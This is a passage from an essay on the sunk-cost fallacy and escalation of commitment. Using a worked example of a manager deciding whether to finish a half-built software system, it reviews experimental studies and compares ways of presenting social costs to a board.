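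Handovers can also do harm when the new person can't check what the last one did. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied an Indian bank that also moved its loan officers after three years. The loans were one-year crop loans to farmers who kept no accounts, so officers relied on their own impressions of each borrower. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected time at a branch were 10 per cent more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18 per cent for the last three months and 22 per cent for the last month. The officers seem to have taken less care over loans that would fall due after they had left, when nobody could tell whose fault a default was. They were more careful about risks a successor could find, and near the end of their time at a branch they were less likely to lend to farmers with an earlier default on record.

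A new reviewer of the software system could check the rival's price, the cost of finishing and the test results. The £95,000 of lost help is harder to check, like an officer's impression of a farmer. The manager knows the engineers best, so the reviewer would have to rely partly on her account of how they would react, even though she loses £35,500 if the firm switches.

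## Can social costs be estimated without self-deception?

Defenders of a separate sunk-cost rule worry that a manager who wants to continue can always claim social costs large enough to justify it, since nobody else can easily check them. She may believe the claim herself. Doody argues that people want a flattering story for their future selves as well as for others. "The engineers would never forgive me" is a more flattering reason to finish than "I can't bear to have been wrong", because it makes her sound considerate. A manager protecting her pride could therefore overestimate social costs without realising it.

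### Asking for evidence and weighing it

Conlon and Parks (1987), in *Information Requests in the Context of Escalation*, tested whether people look for evidence that suits them. They gave 72 MBA students a computer version of Staw's exercise about the two divisions and let them request files about the project's past or its prospects. Of the students responsible for an earlier failure, 75 per cent asked for a file about the past, against about 25 per cent of the others. Many researchers took this to show that people responsible for a failure look for ways to defend it.

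Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, doubted this. The original study had only twelve students in each group, and the most popular file about the past explained why research projects had succeeded or failed over the previous five years, which anyone deciding whether to carry on would want to read. They repeated the study with 269 people, 176 of whom could ask for information. Among those responsible for a failure, 70 per cent chose a file about the past, against 59 to 76 per cent in the other groups. They also offered expert opinions, each labelled as supporting or criticising the original decision. Of those responsible for a failure, 39 per cent chose a supportive opinion, against 46 per cent of the others. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers’ information search and evaluation*,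 found no such bias in three studies of consumers looking for information before a choice.

Schultze and colleagues think the bias they did find, in how people judge information, is harder to avoid, because people can easily check that they have read both sides but may not notice that they judged one more strictly. The manager might ask a sceptical engineer whether the team would really stop helping her, hear that it wouldn't, and decide that this engineer has never understood the team. She may also be selective in what she then tells the board. In an experiment by David Caldwell and Charles O'Reilly (1982), people whose chosen course had failed filtered the information they passed on.

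Asking for information may still help. In both versions of the exercise, people responsible for a failure put extra money into it only when they had no chance to request information. In the later version, they gave the failing division an average of €4.72 million out of €8 million when they could not request information, and €3.74 million when they could. They never read what they requested, because the experimenters told them there was no time. Schultze and colleagues did not test the difference between these averages directly, but stopping to consider what one would need to know may itself help.

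### Does it help to state the figures?

Stating what each option will bring in future might reduce the influence of sunk costs. According to Haita (2014), in *Sunk-Cost Fallacy with Partial Reversibility*, Tan and Yates (1995), in *Sunk Cost Effects*, found that people were less biased when the problem spelled out the expected returns. In the same study, students who had learned the sunk-cost rule followed it in problems like those in their textbooks, but not when choosing between two resorts near Singapore.

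Other experiments are less encouraging. *Escalation of Commitment with Transparent Future Outcomes* reports that undergraduates in an investment exercise escalated even when they had full information about the alternatives and estimates of their returns. Haita gave people a laboratory task in which they knew every price, and the best plan was to sell all their units of one asset and buy a cheaper equivalent. The sample as a whole showed no sunk-cost effect, but this is weak evidence that clear figures prevent one, because even in the group that had paid nothing, only 27 per cent found the best plan.

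An estimate may also come too late to affect the decision. Arkes and Hutzel (2000), in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, reused the scenario of the plane that radar cannot detect. They told some students that a marketing department with a good record put the plane's chance of financial success at 34 per cent. Among these students, 26 of the 37 whose company had nearly finished the plane would complete it, while 11 of the 38 whose company had not begun would start one. Without the estimate, the numbers were 24 of 37 and 7 of 36. The estimate barely changed the gap between finishing and starting, though part of that gap comes from the low cost of finishing, as in the original study.

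In a second experiment, 230 students estimated the plane's chances of success either before or after deciding whether to fund it. Those who decided first gave an average of 57 per cent, and those who estimated first gave 50. Arkes and Hutzel conclude that people decide and then adjust the estimate to fit. The evidence is incomplete, because only students who had voted to continue had a reason to raise their estimates, and the rise was not significantly larger among them.

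Even a small shift in the manager's estimate could change which option looks better. If her estimate of the extra risk of losing the promotion rose by seven percentage points after she had made up her mind, the estimated reputational cost of switching would rise by £14,000. Finishing would then look £9,000 better than switching, instead of £5,000 worse.

### Stopping too soon

People also abandon projects they should finish. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, traced this to mental budgets. People set a spending limit for a purpose and stop when they reach it, even if spending more would be worthwhile. Suppose there were no rival product and the manager had set aside £600,000 for her system. Finishing would still be worth £100,000 to the firm, but she might stop because the budget had run out. She would be basing her decision on past spending,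 as in the usual sunk-cost fallacy, but stopping too early instead of continuing too long.

Other evidence suggests the same tendency. Ting found in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment* that larger sunk costs made people less likely to continue when progress towards the goal was held constant. *Mnemonomics* describes geologists who became less willing to keep drilling as dry wells and spending mounted, though their reluctance may have been sensible.

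A manager who leaves out social costs can also stop too soon. Suppose her colleagues' help was worth £10,000 a quarter instead of £5,000, and they would never give it again. The firm would lose £190,000 of help and £10,000 of her time to gain £150,000. Comparing only the software's price and value would still favour the rival product, but buying it would leave the firm £50,000 worse off.

People can still have these costs in mind when the paperwork leaves them out. *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste* discusses Senator Denton's argument that ending a public works project after spending $1.1 billion would be an unconscionable waste. It also points out that voters and opponents can attack a politician who stops such a project, treating the decision as an admission of failure. In 1981 Senator Percy tried to end funding for the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway by telling the Senate that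 no coal company had shown interest in using it, although carrying coal was one of its main purposes. The Senate voted down the amendment. Arkes and Hutzel think the argument was bound to fail because low estimates of success do not change such decisions. But some senators may have been worried about blame or about jobs in their states, and Percy could not rebut a worry that nobody had stated. If a cost is written down, for example as "£95,000 for lost help", a colleague can ask where the number came from.

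### Predicting how others will react

The manager's figures are predictions about other people, and there is little evidence on how accurate such predictions are. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* notes that adults expect others to honour sunk costs, so she may be right that her colleagues would want to finish. But she could be right about that and still misjudge how they would treat her for changing course. In the experiments by John and colleagues, people expected changing their minds to make them look more intelligent, but only by about half as much as it did.

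Nobody seems to have compared managers' predictions of how colleagues will react to a cancelled project with what those colleagues then did. An organisation could do this with little effort. The manager would write down which requests she expects each colleague to refuse, and six months later someone would check her list against what happened. After a few cancellations, the firm would know whether its managers tend to overestimate resentment, and by how much.

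### Questions to ask about a claimed social cost

Until then, the manager and the board can only question each estimate, starting with exactly who would react and how. They can check a claim like "these five engineers would stop covering for my projects" with the engineers, but "the team would be demoralised" is too vague to check. Suppose each of the five gives a fifth of the help, and the manager can name only two who would refuse for good. The lost help is then worth £38,000 instead of £95,000, and switching is better by £62,000.

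It also helps to imagine that a predecessor had spent the £600,000. The engineers would still have given up their weekends, so some of their resentment would remain. Doubts about the manager's foresight would mostly disappear, because she would not have made the original choice. A loss that disappears in this way can still be real, but it is hers, not the firm's. If she can't say why the loss would disappear, she may be describing her reluctance to admit a mistake.

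Another check is whether the estimate rises with the sum spent, and if so, why. Colleagues may mind losing a bigger project more because more of them worked on it for longer. But suppose a contractor had overcharged the firm by £200,000, so that the same half-built system had cost £800,000. The engineers would have lost the same number of weekends. If the manager's estimate of their resentment still rises, she is probably counting the money itself.

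She should then say how long the loss would last and what would show it had ended, such as an engineer agreeing to work a weekend again. She also needs to estimate how much standing she would lose by finishing, which people committed to a project are likely to neglect. Ting found that they devalue the courses they did not choose, so she may give the rival product less credit than her colleagues do.

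Finally, she can ask how far her estimates would have to change to reverse the decision. Switching is better if its net social cost is below £150,000. After allowing for the £20,000 risk of exposure if she finishes, that cost is £145,000 if her colleagues never help again and £67,600 if they help again after a year. The table shows how far each estimate would have to move, with the others unchanged, for finishing to be as good as switching.

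| Estimate | Her figure | Break-even if colleagues never help again | Break-even if they help after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing the promotion after switching | 50% | 52.5% | 91% |
| Value of the promotion | £200,000 | £217,000 | £475,000 |
| Colleagues' help, per quarter | £5,000 | £5,260 | £28,400 |
| Cost of repairing rapport | £10,000 | £15,000 | £92,400 |
| Chance that the board compares the products after she finishes | 20% | 15% | None: switching is better even at 0% |

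If the resentment is permanent, she can't settle the decision by calculation, because nobody can distinguish a 50 per cent chance of missing a promotion from a 52.5 per cent chance. If it fades within a year, switching would still be better even if she were badly wrong about any one of the other figures.

### Three ways to present the decision

The manager could give the board the project figures alone, a single total that includes social costs, or the project figures followed by the social costs on separate lines.

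| Practice | What the board would read |
|---|---|
| Project figures only | Buying is better by £150,000. |
| One total | Buying is better by £5,000. |
| Separate lines | On the project, buying is better by £150,000. Against that, the firm would lose £105,000 in help and time if colleagues never helped again, or £27,600 if they helped again after a year. The manager's own prospects would fall by £40,000. |

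Presenting only the project figures has the most direct evidence, because researchers have tested whether people can learn the rule. Fennema and Perkins (2008), in *Mental budgeting versus marginal decision making*, found that accountants, MBA students and accounting undergraduates made better decisions than psychology undergraduates. People who had taken more courses in managerial accounting did better, but those with more years of financial work did not. Milovanska-Farrington and Mateer (2025), in *Does Learning Economics Make You Less Susceptible to the Sunk Cost Fallacy?*, gave 256 students eight questions before and after a lesson of about ten minutes that included a song from *Frozen*. The average susceptibility score fell from 10.5 to 8.9 out of 40. The study had no control group, and the students answered the second time straight after the lesson. The fall was clear only among those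 who had studied economics before, and answers about time already spent, the same kind of cost as the engineers' weekends, did not improve significantly.

Enforcing the sunk-cost rule can also lead people to hide their other motives. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites a bank whose loan officers evaded its attempt to remove the bias from their decisions, though the bank's results seem to have improved overall. A software manager who is not allowed to mention her colleagues could instead inflate the expected cost of installing the rival product by £100,000.

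A single total can in principle include everything, and the finding that people are less biased when they see future returns partly supports using one. But the other experiments suggest that people may weigh evidence in favour of their earlier choice and fit their estimates to a decision they have already made. A board that sees only "£5,000" can't tell that the figure would have been £82,400 if the manager had assumed that resentment fades.

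The evidence for separate lines is indirect, and no experiment seems to have compared the three practices. Fennema and Perkins found that having to justify a decision improved the choices of people with substantial work experience, but not those of others. They also found that people could reach sound decisions without ignoring sunk costs, so the £600,000 can appear on the page, provided it counts equally against both options. *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique* considers whether making people answer for how they reached a decision helps them stop, and notes that few studies have looked at what does. Separate lines give the board something specific to question and show who would bear each cost.

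They work less well for the manager's own £40,000. Few people would tell their board that they want a promotion, so she may leave that line blank and raise the figure for lost help instead. If she sees the project figures first, she also learns that she needs £150,000 of social costs to justify finishing. She should therefore make the estimates before the comparison, even if the board reads them afterwards. She already knows the price of the rival product, so someone who hasn't seen it could ask the engineers what they would do.
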